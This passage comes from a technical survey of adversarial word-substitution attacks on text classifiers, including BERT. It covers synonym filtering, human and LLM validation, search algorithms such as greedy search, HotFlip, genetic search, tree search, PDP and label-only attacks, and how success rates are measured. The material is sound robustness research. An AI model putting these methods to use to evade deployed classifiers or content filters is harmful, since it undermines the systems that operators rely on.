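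Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in news items, obtained 30 candidates for each from three of these sources, and sorted the candidates using WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
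| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting kept antonyms out, as intended, but BERT occasionally produced one. Chiang and Lee describe the words in the last column as mostly unrelated to the original. But WordNet's synonym lists are short, so the column probably contains some acceptable replacements. Thirty candidates is also a lot, and the nearest eight may be better than the rest.

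Attacks therefore filter their candidates, but each filter checks only one property. A part-of-speech filter stops a noun from replacing an adjective, but "good" and "bad" are both adjectives. A language-model filter removes replacements that make the text improbable, but "a bad film" is about as probable as "a good film". A sentence-similarity filter turns the original and altered text into vectors and requires the angle between them to be small. TextFooler compares only the text within seven words of the replacement. Since the other words stay the same, even a replacement that reverses the meaning may move the vector only slightly. Chiang and Lee found that similarity filters can let through replacements that change the meaning, and that the grammar checker LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms.

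### One sentence, step by step

Jia and colleagues combine counter-fitted neighbours with a language-model filter. One of the reviews in their paper, of a *Cinderella* sequel, contains the sentence "The biggest letdown is a lack of a story." To find candidates for "biggest", they first look up its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted table of 50,000 words and discard any beyond a fixed distance. A language model then scores each neighbour in its surroundings, up to $W = 6$ words on each side. Write $q(w)$ for the probability that the model gives this short passage when the word $w$ stands at position $i$. A neighbour $w$ stays in the candidate set $S(x,i)$ if it lowers the log-probability by at most 5:

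$$\log q(x_i) - \log q(w) \le 5.$$

If the logarithms are natural, a kept replacement can make the passage up to $e^5 \approx 148$ times less probable. Suppose, with invented scores, that the original passage scores −40 and the version with "greatest" scores −42. Then "greatest" stays, but a neighbour that lowers the score to −46 is removed. The same steps give the candidates for "letdown", "lack" and every other word, with the rest of the text in its original form.

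"Greatest" passed the filter, and it does no harm. But in the same review "the worst of the vignettes" became "the toughest of the vignettes", and in others "incredible" became "unthinkable" and "till" became "unless". The threshold is relative, so an improbable replacement can pass if the original wording is equally improbable. This may explain some of the stranger results, such as the attack changing "how the did it", presumably a typo for "how they did it", to "how the am it". All these examples come from successful attacks, so they are probably worse than the average candidate.

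The construction also leaves 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the table without neighbours, so the attacker can't replace them. Words outside the table can't change either. A classifier could therefore achieve high certified accuracy by relying on words that the attacker can't change. Jia and colleagues do not consider this a valid way to become robust in general, so they deleted every word outside the table from the IMDB reviews. They kept the words in the table that have no neighbours, so a classifier may still have been able to rely on those.

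### Symmetric lists and fixed lists

Nearest-neighbour lists are not symmetric. Suppose three words lie on a line at 0, 1 and 1.5, and an attacker may replace each word only with its nearest neighbour. The attacker can replace the word at 0 with the word at 1, but not the reverse, because the word at 1 is closer to the word at 1.5.

Symmetry matters because a deployed classifier receives the altered text $x'$, not the original $x$. A certificate computed from $x'$ proves that every text in $B_r(x')$ gets the same label as $x'$. If the lists depend only on the word and are symmetric, $x$ belongs to $B_r(x')$ whenever $x'$ belongs to $B_r(x)$, so the certificate also proves that the attacker has not changed the prediction. Without symmetry, $x$ may lie outside the certified set. Certificates that use random substitutions compare random copies of the original with random copies of the altered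 text, and the guarantee weakens if the two groups have little in common. Asymmetry can reduce this overlap, because if the original word is missing from its replacement's list, no copy of the altered text will contain it at that position. The synonym table of Ye and colleagues is symmetric, which helps with both problems.

One can make neighbour lists symmetric by adding the missing reverse pairs or by keeping only mutual pairs. Treating all words connected by a chain of neighbours as a single word would make the classifier robust by construction, but Jia and colleagues found that this would merge 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". In the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, a word can move along such a chain through several replacements and drift away from its original meaning, so Jia and colleagues allow only one replacement at each position.

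Lists that depend on context complicate proofs in another way. Many proofs combine the lists for separate positions, which works only if each list is known before any word changes. If changing the third word affects which words are allowed in fifth place, a proof can still cover every word that might become available there, but covering this larger set makes the proof more likely to fail. Jia and colleagues avoid the difficulty by computing every list from the original text. However, the language model then never scores two replacements together, so two words that are fine separately may make nonsense when combined. The lists are also not symmetric, since computing them from the altered text could give different results.

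### Do people still see the same label?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the original meaning of the texts. Workers answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The study used 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten ratings of each example. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues suggest.

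Alzantot and colleagues had found that 92.3% of responses matched the original sentiment. The two results are compatible, because a negative review can lose much of its meaning and still be negative. A substitution can also keep the meaning but change the label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" and the task is to tell modern from early modern English. Some of TextFooler's output seems to lose both, however. It changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier's prediction moved from negative to positive. It is debatable whether the new prediction is wrong.

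The wording of the question also affects the ratings. According to the appendix of *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, people tend to call two texts similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. Even with the clearer question, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. In a separate test, workers tried to tell altered sentences from originals and were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 57% of the altered sentences and mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

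Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the vectors of a word and its replacement, and they raised this to 0.9. For vectors of length one, $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the largest permitted distance falls from 1 to about 0.45. They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole texts and rejected replacements that introduced errors LanguageTool could detect. They did not change the search method or the BERT classifiers under attack.

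| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Accuracy under attack rose because the permitted set had shrunk, not because the classifiers had improved. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing only this limit brought the attack's success rate on IMDB back up to 87.1%. Removing only the limit on text similarity gave 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check gave 15.0%.

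Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the stricter limits probably exclude many good replacements as well as bad ones, and the low success rates don't measure how robust models are to the good replacements that were excluded.

For *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of altered texts for five language tasks, Wang and colleagues had five workers label each text and kept it only if at least four chose the original label. In sentiment classification, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% before any filtering to 9.0% after all of it. SememePSO, which uses HowNet, and BERT-ATTACK, which uses a masked language model, also lost about 90% of their successes. This gives no reason to think that one source of replacement words is much safer than another, though the attacks also differ in how they search.

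Human review accounts for only part of the loss of around 90% that the abstract attributes to changed meanings and misled annotators. Automatic filters had already removed 60–80% of the examples, which either did not fool two other models or had more than 15% of their words changed. Workers then rejected 50–70% of the remaining texts, 30–40% because they disagreed on the label and 20–30% because the majority chose a different one. This rejection rate may overstate the problem for attacks in general, because every text the workers saw had already fooled three classifiers, and good classifiers should all change their answer when the correct label has changed.

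*Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) shows what kinds of bad replacements still pass the checks. Among 1,800 customer reviews that TextFooler had altered, 598 contained a word with an inconsistent inflection or part of speech, such as "technician" for "technical". Another 100 had altered names, including one where "china", the country, became "porcelain". The average rating was 2.82 on a scale from 1 ("very close" to the original) to 5 ("very different"). Only the changes to names were statistically significantly linked to worse ratings.

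Tonni and colleagues then added filters against all these faults and against foreign words, and applied them to the 449 reviews with the worst ratings. The new versions of 247 of these reviews received better ratings. Some of this improvement may be chance, because most reviews in the study had a single rating, and texts chosen for a bad rating tend to get a better one when rated again. Closeness is also different from keeping the label, which in this experiment was the reviewer's gender and stayed the same however the review was worded.

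### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so some researchers use language models instead. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two models on restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. Five other workers had labelled each review before and after the edit. The answers from gpt-oss-120b matched the human majority on whether an opinion had stayed the same in 92% of pairs, about as often as a single worker matched the majority of the other four. Those from Qwen3-32B matched in 77–84% of pairs, and the mismatches were mostly cases where it labelled an opinion as changed and the workers did not.

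In 89 of the 529 pairs, the edit failed to change the intended opinion. The judges rejected 84% of these failed edits. They may do worse on adversarial examples, because people wrote these edits, whereas an attack selects replacements that fool a neural network, and a language model acting as judge might share some of the classifier's weaknesses.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) identifies another risk, in benchmarks of sentence pairs that differ only slightly. If a language model follows the intended label more faithfully than people do, it will not flag the pairs whose label people reject. High overall agreement can hide these misses. A better measure of a judge for word substitutions is therefore the share of human-rejected texts that it also rejects.

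### The objection that substitution covers too little

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object that, even with better candidates, replacing one word with another can't produce most paraphrases and doesn't test whether a classifier understands negation. They also warn that a classifier may be expected to give the same answer even when a replacement from an automatic list changes the meaning. Training a sentiment classifier to do so could teach it to ignore the difference between "good" and "bad".

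They propose *semantic robustness* instead. A linguistic rule $R$ takes a text $s$ and produces a set $S'$ of new texts that share some linguistic feature. For the rule they call shallow negation, "the movie was good" gives "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and similar texts. The right label changes, and the classifier's prediction has to change with it. An imaginary oracle, which is always right, rejects any text that doesn't belong to the task, such as a risotto recipe among film reviews. If $p$ is the classifier's performance on the task, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and $p'$ is its performance on the new texts, it is $\tau$-semantically robust for $R$ and $s$ when

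$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \ge p - \tau.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.1$, for example, the average on the new texts must be at least 0.8.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained classifiers on film-review sentences and on a smaller collection of difficult sentences compiled by experts. They tested both ordinary models and models trained to resist word substitution, using templates to generate texts with particular linguistic features. They report that semantic robustness can improve performance on complex features where models with the usual kind of robustness fail.

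The main reply is that one can check a narrow property exactly. The lists show whether a text belongs to a substitution set, and one can then test every text in the set or try to prove that none changes the prediction. Semantic robustness needs an oracle, which in practice means people, and templates cover only some of the ways to negate a sentence. Semantic robustness is also an average, so a classifier can meet the definition and still fail on the one text that an attacker chooses. The average rules out failures only when $p = 1$ and $\tau = 0$. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska themselves show that a linguistic rule can describe ordinary word substitution, so researchers can measure both.

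This is a good reply to the complaint about coverage, provided that nobody presents robustness to substitution as understanding of language. The complaint about changed meanings still stands, because if the set contains "just memorable", an exact check still penalises a classifier for a reasonable answer, and the only remedy is to inspect the set itself.

### Auditing a candidate set by hand

The human studies suggest a practical procedure.

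1. Compute all the lists from the original texts and save them, together with the thresholds and the versions of the embeddings and software. Count the positions without alternatives. If the certificate needs symmetric lists, look for missing reverse pairs.
2. Draw a random sample of single replacements in their original sentences, to estimate how many candidates are bad. Add a random sample of texts that use the whole budget, because two or three acceptable replacements can still be unacceptable together.
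3. Show each altered text to at least five people, without the original, and ask them to classify it. Include some unaltered texts to see how often people disagree with the official label anyway. Questions about meaning and grammar should be separate.
4. Decide in advance what counts as a bad text, for instance one where fewer than four of the five people choose the original label. Remove bad pairs from the lists without looking at the classifier's predictions. Otherwise it is too easy to remove the very replacements that the classifier can't handle.
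5. After the attack or the enumeration, give people the texts that changed the prediction and report how many kept their label. Attacks may favour bad candidates, so the random samples are a poor guide to this number.

A random sample of 300 candidates can contain no bad ones even if 1% of all candidates are bad, and this would happen about 5% of the time. Even a low rate of changed labels matters when the set is large. If one in a thousand of the 116,961 texts in the earlier example had a changed label, there would be over a hundred such texts, and the input would count as not robust if the classifier correctly followed the new label on just one of them. Proofs are safer in this respect because a proof for the whole set also covers the acceptable texts in it. Bad candidates can therefore lower certified accuracy but can't inflate it.

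## Searching the set for an adversarial example

Once a researcher has defined the perturbation set, attacking a classifier becomes an optimisation problem. Let $M(x')$ be the margin on a text $x'$, meaning the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. With a budget of $r$, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x' \in B_r(x)} M(x'),$$

and an adversarial example exists if this minimum is below zero. The attacker can also look for the smallest number of changes that works:

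$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

Yang and colleagues use a single search to lower the score of the correct class while changing few words. An attack that changes fewer words also gives a tighter upper bound on the safe radius.

Many attacks track the probability of the right class instead of the margin. This makes no difference with two classes, but with four news categories, the right class can fall to 30% and still be predicted if the other three share the rest evenly. An attack may therefore do better by raising the probability of one particular wrong class.

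Most published comparisons of these searches date from 2018 to 2024 and used convolutional networks, LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word) and BERT. Their success rates are outdated as measurements of classifiers but still useful for comparing the searches, because a weak search misses adversarial examples for the same reasons on an old classifier as on a new one.

### Why the nearest example is hard to find

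Finding the nearest adversarial example is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method that is always right. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

Each variable in a satisfiability formula can correspond to one position in a text, where the original word stands for "false" and its only alternative stands for "true". A neural network can evaluate the formula and predict the wrong class exactly when the formula is true. An adversarial example then exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method that always found the nearest adversarial example would also solve satisfiability quickly.

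The result concerns the worst case, with no limit on the budget and, as Yang and colleagues point out, no restrictions on the task or the network. The problem is easier for an additive classifier or a small fixed budget, but for large sets and ordinary networks, researchers use searches that may miss the best example.

### Greedy search by word importance

A greedy search makes the best single change, keeps it, and repeats. This is exact for the earlier additive classifier, with its margin of 1.5. The search takes the largest drop, 0.9, and then the next largest, 0.7, and no other pair of changes would lower the margin further.

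It also uses many queries, where a query is one run of the classifier on one text. With 20 open positions and eight alternatives at each, the first step takes 160 queries, the second 152 and the third 144.

TextFooler saves queries by ranking the words only once. It deletes each word in turn, measures how far the correct class's score falls, and then replaces words in descending order of importance until the prediction changes. For the same text this takes at most 181 queries: one for the original, 20 for the deletions and 160 for the replacements. Roth and colleagues describe other ways to rank words, such as masking each word or measuring the gradient's size at its position. They cite a comparison in which several of these rankings performed about equally well and gradients needed the least computation.

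However, deleting a word can change the margin by a different amount than replacing it. Suppose the four words in the additive example contribute 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2 to the margin, and their worst replacements contribute 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. Ranking the words by deletion puts the last one first, although replacing it lowers the margin by only 0.2. The search then needs three changes, with margins of 1.3, 0.4 and −0.3, when replacing the first two words would be enough. With a budget of two changes, it would report that the classifier had withstood the attack.

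### When two words matter only together

Even a greedy search that tests every replacement can fail if words interact. Suppose a review praises "a superb cast, a brilliant script and plenty of fun". The classifier's margin is the value of the stronger adjective plus the value of the final noun, minus 1.0. The weaker adjective is ignored, much as a convolutional network with max-pooling keeps only the strongest response of each filter. "Superb" and "brilliant" are worth 1.4 each, and "fun" is worth 0.6. The only allowed replacements are "fine" for "superb", "clever" for "brilliant" and "amusement" for "fun", worth 0.2 each.

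| Words replaced | Margin |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| "superb" | 1.0 |
| "brilliant" | 1.0 |
| "fun" | 0.6 |
| "fun" and one adjective | 0.6 |
| "superb" and "brilliant" | −0.2 |
| all three | −0.6 |

Greedy search replaces "fun" first, because replacing either adjective alone does not lower the margin. No second substitution lowers the margin further, so the search fails with a budget of two substitutions, even though replacing both adjectives would have fooled the classifier.

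Greedy search has a guarantee if such combinations cannot occur. Let $g(A)$ be the largest fall in the margin that the attacker can achieve by changing words only at the positions in $A$. This function is submodular if, for every $A \subseteq B$ and every position $i$ outside $B$,

$$g(A \cup \{i\}) - g(A) \;\ge\; g(B \cup \{i\}) - g(B).$$

Adding a position to a small set must therefore help the attacker at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. For the additive classifier, the two gains are always equal. The review violates the condition because letting the attacker change "brilliant" adds nothing at first but adds 1.2 once the attacker may also change "superb".

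If $g$ is submodular, a greedy search that adds the best position each time achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest fall possible within the budget, provided it also finds the best combination of words at the chosen positions. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) brought this guarantee to text in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* by proving that the attacker's objective is submodular for some common types of network under simplifying assumptions.

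But 63% of the largest fall may not be enough to change the label. If the margin is 1.0 and the best attack lowers it by 1.2, greedy search is guaranteed to lower it by only 0.76. The guarantee is more informative when the attack fails. If greedy search lowers the same margin by 0.6, no attack with the same budget can lower it by more than 0.6/0.63, or about 0.95, so the classifier is robust at that budget. This reasoning proves robustness only for networks that have been shown to be submodular.

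### Beam search and gradient-guided swaps

Beam search keeps the best $b$ texts at each step instead of one. With $b = 2$, it keeps the review without "fun" and one of the reviews with a single adjective replaced. The next step tries every further change to both, so it finds the pair of adjectives. A wider beam can still drop a useful text if many other changes look better at first.

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, makes each step much cheaper by using the network's gradients. Let $J$ be the loss, which is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. Replacing the word $a$ at position $i$ with $b$ changes the loss by approximately

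$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}},$$

where $x_i^{(a)}$ is the input that switches the word $a$ on or off at that position. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every word at every position. For a budget $r$ and beam width $b$, the search needs on the order of $br$ passes in each direction. Testing each change separately would take on the order of $brL|V|$ queries, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. For a beam of ten, three changes, 20 words and a vocabulary of 20,000, the comparison is between about 30 passes in each direction and 12 million queries.

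In an experiment that changed characters in news items, HotFlip's beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when the wrong class had to reach 90% confidence. Greedy search was less effective, especially when the required confidence was high.

The gradient is only an estimate. Roth and colleagues note that it treats the loss as nearly linear and holds all other words fixed, and that probably neither assumption is true in most cases. If "superb" scored very slightly above "brilliant", the gradient would predict a fall of about 1.2 from replacing "superb", although the actual fall would be almost zero. This error happens to help here, because the search replaces "superb" first and "brilliant" next, and so finds the pair that exact greedy search misses. In another case, it could just as easily waste a change. A common remedy is to use the gradient to shortlist texts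 and then run the classifier on each one.

### Genetic and particle swarm search

The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues needs only the classifier's scores. It starts with a population of copies of the text, each with a random word replaced, and ranks them by the classifier's score for the wrong class. It then picks pairs of parents, with higher-ranked copies more likely to be chosen, and builds each child by taking every word at random from either parent. It also makes a new replacement in some children. The cycle repeats until the classifier mislabels a child or the search reaches its limit.

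Mixing parents can solve the problem of the two adjectives. If one parent contains "fine" and the other "clever", on average a quarter of their children will contain both. However, neither parent scores better than the original review, so selection does not favor them.

Particle swarm search, which the attack SememePSO uses, also works with many texts at once. It changes each text partly at random and partly to bring it closer to either that text's own best version so far or the best version of any text. Roth and colleagues cite a comparison in which particle swarm search reliably found good solutions but used many queries.

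### Tree search

La Malfa and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method known for its use in game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a set of positions to change. The root represents the original text, its children represent single positions, their children represent pairs, and so on. The search repeats four steps.

1. It selects the leaf $v$ with the highest value of
$$\frac{Q(v)}{N(v)} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(v')}{N(v)}},$$
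where $Q(v)$ is the reward recorded there, $N(v)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $v'$ is its parent.
2. It expands that node by adding one child for each further position.
3. For each child it samples replacement words, 1,000 times in their experiments, and records the largest fall in the network's confidence.
4. It passes this result up the tree to update the values used in the selection.

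The square root raises the score of nodes that the search has rarely visited. Suppose the root of the review's tree has had 20 visits and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the value La Malfa and colleagues use. "Fun" has an average reward of 0.4 after 12 visits, so its score is 0.75. "Superb" has an average reward of zero after two visits, so its score is 0.87. The search therefore chooses "superb", from which it can reach the pair that works. La Malfa and colleagues record the largest fall rather than the average because an average could hide one effective replacement among a thousand bad ones.

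In theory, the probability of choosing a suboptimal change tends to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit. Any real search stops after a finite number, so failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that the set contains none.

With a single replacement and a common type of embedding, the search found an adversarial example for about 81% of the SST sentences but only about 40% of the IMDB reviews. Results also varied greatly between texts. In one news item, classified with 53% confidence, a single replacement could change the label at 47 of the 48 positions. In another, classified with 86% confidence, no single replacement at any of the 42 positions changed it. Some successful replacements had quite different meanings from the original words, such as "gratifying" for "horrible", so they are weaker evidence about robustness to synonyms.

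### Pseudo-dynamic programming

Yang and colleagues start from a method that would be exact if it had unlimited time. It goes through the open positions one by one, combining every text it has so far with every candidate word at the next position, until it has built the full substitution set. Their attack, pseudo-dynamic programming (PDP), modifies this method to keep the number of texts manageable.

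1. Begin with a list that contains only the original text.
2. Keep the $K$ texts on the list to which the classifier gives the lowest scores for the right class.
3. For each position not yet used, draw some of these texts, try every candidate there, and note the lowest score. Choose the position where this score is lowest.
4. Combine all $K$ texts with every candidate at that position, including the original word.
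5. If any text on the new list fools the classifier within the budget, stop and return the best one. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Because the original word is always a candidate, a text can pass through a step unchanged. In the review example, the attack first tries substitutes for "fun" and then for "superb". If $K = 4$, the list still includes the review in which only "superb" has changed, and the next step finds the adversarial example that changes just the two adjectives. If $K = 2$, the list keeps only texts in which "fun" has been replaced, so the attack misses that example and finds one with three changes.

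Yang and colleagues compared PDP with TextFooler and SememePSO using the same candidate sets of up to five synonyms per position. They attacked correctly classified texts and counted an example only if it changed less than 25% of the words. The results for BERT were as follows.

| Texts | Measure | TextFooler | SememePSO | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Review (single sentences) | Success rate | 33.8% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
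| | Words changed | 14.0% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Success rate | 71.4% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| | Words changed | 8.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | Success rate | 63.6% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
| | Words changed | 15.8% | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Since the classifier and the rules were the same, the differences come from the search. A researcher who used only TextFooler on the single sentences would conclude that 66% of the correct answers withstand word substitution, but PDP shows that at most 35% do. The number of changed words also fell most on the long reviews, probably because a long text offers more combinations for a simple search to miss. For the LSTM, PDP needed to change fewer words than both other attacks on 599 IMDB reviews, but on only 33 of the single sentences.

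SememePSO came close to PDP on two of the three datasets but fell 26 percentage points behind on SNLI, where TextFooler also beat SememePSO. The ranking of the searches therefore varies by dataset, so one can't rely on it for a new task. It is also unknown how many examples PDP missed.

### A budget of one word

With a budget of one, the search doesn't have to consider interactions, only which word to place where. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, define two measures for this case. Let $D^+$ be the set of texts that the classifier gets right and $V$ its vocabulary. The flip capability $\kappa(w)$ of a word $w$ is the share of texts in $D^+$ whose prediction becomes wrong when $w$ replaces some word in the text. The robustness $\rho$ is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position produces such a flip. The two are related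 by

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w),$$

so $\rho$ is one minus the average flip capability.

Robust accuracy can be zero even when $\rho$ is high. Suppose there are three texts and a vocabulary of four words. "Online" flips the first two texts, "market" flips the third, and the other two words flip none. The flip capabilities are 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, so $\rho$ is 75%. Yet every text has an adversarial example with one change, so robust accuracy is zero. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, even a $\rho$ of 99.99% would mean an average of three successful words per text.

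Computing the measures exactly requires placing every word at every position of every text. For a BERT classifier, this took Xu and colleagues 197 GPU hours on AG News and 115 on Movie Review. The resulting $\rho$ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on Movie Review, so an average word could flip about 9% and 16% of the texts, respectively. The top 0.1% of words could each flip at least 38.7% and 49.4%.

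The faster method masks each word in turn and uses the gradient there to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. It then runs the classifier on the most promising replacements and stops after $m$ failures in a row. Next it tries words that have already flipped many other texts of the same class, each at its most promising position, and again stops after $m$ failures. Any flips it misses make $\kappa$ too low and $\rho$ too high, so the estimated $\rho$ is an upper bound that becomes exact as $m$ grows without limit.

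Both measures count every replacement, even those that change the meaning. SP-Attack, the attack by Xu and colleagues, therefore tries the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$ at every position and counts a success only if an automatic sentence-similarity score exceeds 0.8. The next table compares SP-Attack with TextFooler and with CLARE, which takes its replacements from a masked language model and can also insert words.

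| Attack on BERT | Success, AG News | Of these, one word changed | Success, Movie Review | Of these, one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

On Movie Review, TextFooler changed a single word in about half of its successes, so it fooled BERT with one change on roughly 36% of the texts. SP-Attack did so on 93.5%. These classifiers were therefore far less robust to one-word changes than TextFooler's results suggested. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because SP-Attack can use words that TextFooler's synonym lists exclude. Human readers judged that 87% of SP-Attack's texts on AG News and 93% on Movie Review kept their original label, more than for either of the other attacks.

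### Query limits and label-only access

Attacks also differ in the information they need from the classifier. Gradient-based attacks need access to the network itself, and the genetic attack and TextFooler need the scores. Someone testing a commercial service may receive only a label, and the provider may block or charge for large numbers of queries.

Labels alone don't show whether a change has brought the text closer to the border between two classes. In the additive example, the label stays the same as the margin falls from 1.5 to 0.6. Label-only attacks therefore usually replace many words at random until the label changes, then restore as many of the original words as they can without changing it back.

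*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) learns during this second stage which replacements matter. The attack keeps a weight for every candidate at every position. It takes an adversarial example, changes up to five of the replaced words, and checks whether the new text still fools the classifier. If it does, the attack raises the weights of the new words and lowers those of the words they replaced. Otherwise, it does the reverse. The attack also mixes pairs of successful examples and keeps the examples with the fewest changes.

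Yu and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 queries per text and four synonyms per word, and counted only adversarial examples that changed less than 25% of the words. Against BERT on IMDB reviews, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5%, the genetic attack on 50.9% and particle swarm search on 60.3%. TextHacker did best even though the other two attacks used the classifier's scores and it did not. Access to scores cannot make the best possible attack worse, because an attacker can always ignore them. The two score-based searches used their queries less efficiently. A review of 215 words with four alternatives each has 860 single replacements, so 2,000 queries would cover little more than two full rounds of testing. When the limit was raised to 3,000, the success rates of both score-based attacks climbed rapidly but stayed below TextHacker's.

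An attack success rate measured with 2,000 queries only shows how well an attacker can do with that many queries. It may be the right measure for a service that enforces such a limit, but robust accuracy is defined without a query limit and can be far lower than accuracy under a limited attack. A plot of accuracy under attack against the number of queries is more informative. If accuracy is still falling at the last point, the search was too short.

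*SSPAttack*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, describes another attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label. The attack also starts from random replacements, then restores original words wherever the text still fools the classifier, and finally brings the remaining replacements closer in meaning to the originals. In the review with the two adjectives, such an attack could replace all three words, restore "fun", and arrive at the pair that greedy search missed. But restoring words one at a time doesn't always give the fewest changes, because it may stop at a text in which every replacement is necessary even though a different, smaller set would also work.

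All the attacks in the comparison used the same random start, so they all produced the same accuracy under attack. For BERT on the Movie Review sentences, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 1.0%. The searches differed only in the quality of the examples they found. SSPAttack changed 10.6% of the words on average, while TextHoaxer, another label-only attack, changed 11.9%. The 1.0% accuracy therefore does not show which search is better or how robust BERT is at a small budget. Measuring robustness at a small budget would require counting only the examples within that budget, and the accuracy would then also depend on the search.

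Both groups also attacked commercial services. Yu and colleagues fooled Amazon's sentiment classifier on 15 of 20 reviews (75%), compared with 13 (65%) for each of two other label-only attacks. The results show that label-only attacks worked on a deployed system in 2022, but a difference of two reviews is too small to rank them.

### Why success rates disagree

Two papers report very different success rates for the same attack, TextHoaxer. Yu and colleagues report that it succeeded against BERT on 78.8% of IMDB reviews and 52.0% of AG News items. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the random start they used for TextHoaxer reduced accuracy from 90.3% to 0.1% on IMDB and from 93.0% to 2.8% on AG News, which correspond to success rates of 99.9% and 97.0%. The trained classifiers may have differed, and the rules did differ. Yu and colleagues allowed four synonyms and rejected examples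 with too many changes, whereas for Liu and colleagues the random start alone determined whether an attack succeeded.

Roth and colleagues observe that there are no standard attack scenarios and that each paper defines its own constraints. Two papers that both allow 25% of the words to change may still use different perturbation sets. Comparing two searches requires running both on the same set, as Yang and colleagues did.

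The denominator of the success rate can also differ. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test texts right, and an attack fools it on 400 of those. The success rate is 50% of the correctly classified texts but 40% of all texts. Counting the 200 original mistakes as successes raises the rate to 60% of all texts. Accuracy under attack is 40%, because the classifier still gets 400 of the 1,000 texts right. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of correct predictions, and Liu and colleagues report accuracy under attack.

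The average number of changed words can make a better search look worse, because it usually covers only successful attacks. If one search fools the classifier on two texts with two changes each, its average is two. A better search might find the same two examples and a third with eight changes, which raises its average to four. To avoid this, one can compare the searches only on texts where both succeed, or report the share of texts on which each search fools the classifier at every budget.

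A weak search is harder to detect, since its failures look like robustness. One check is to run the search with a budget of one or two substitutions, where every text in the set can often be tested, and count the adversarial examples it misses. Another is to run several different attacks and count a text as surviving only if all of them fail. If two attacks each fool the classifier on half of the texts, accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 50% down to zero, depending on how much their successes overlap. The same applies to repeated runs of a search that uses random choices. Yu and colleagues average their success rates over five runs, which is a fair way to compare attacks, but the classifier is not robust on a text if any of the runs fools it.

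## Checking every substitution at small budgets, and sampling at large ones

When an attack fails, the search may have missed an adversarial example. If the perturbation set is small enough, one can run the classifier on every text in it to find out whether one exists. This gives an exact answer for any classifier, even one that returns only labels. For larger sets, one can run the classifier on a random sample and estimate how many of the texts fool it. But an attack can succeed nearly always even when this estimate is very low.

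### Four problems about the same set

Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems about a perturbation set. The complexity classes below apply when nothing restricts the task or the network.

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find an adversarial example | in NP |
| Find the adversarial example with the fewest changes | NP-hard |
| Prove that there is no adversarial example | in coNP |
| Count the adversarial examples | #P-hard |

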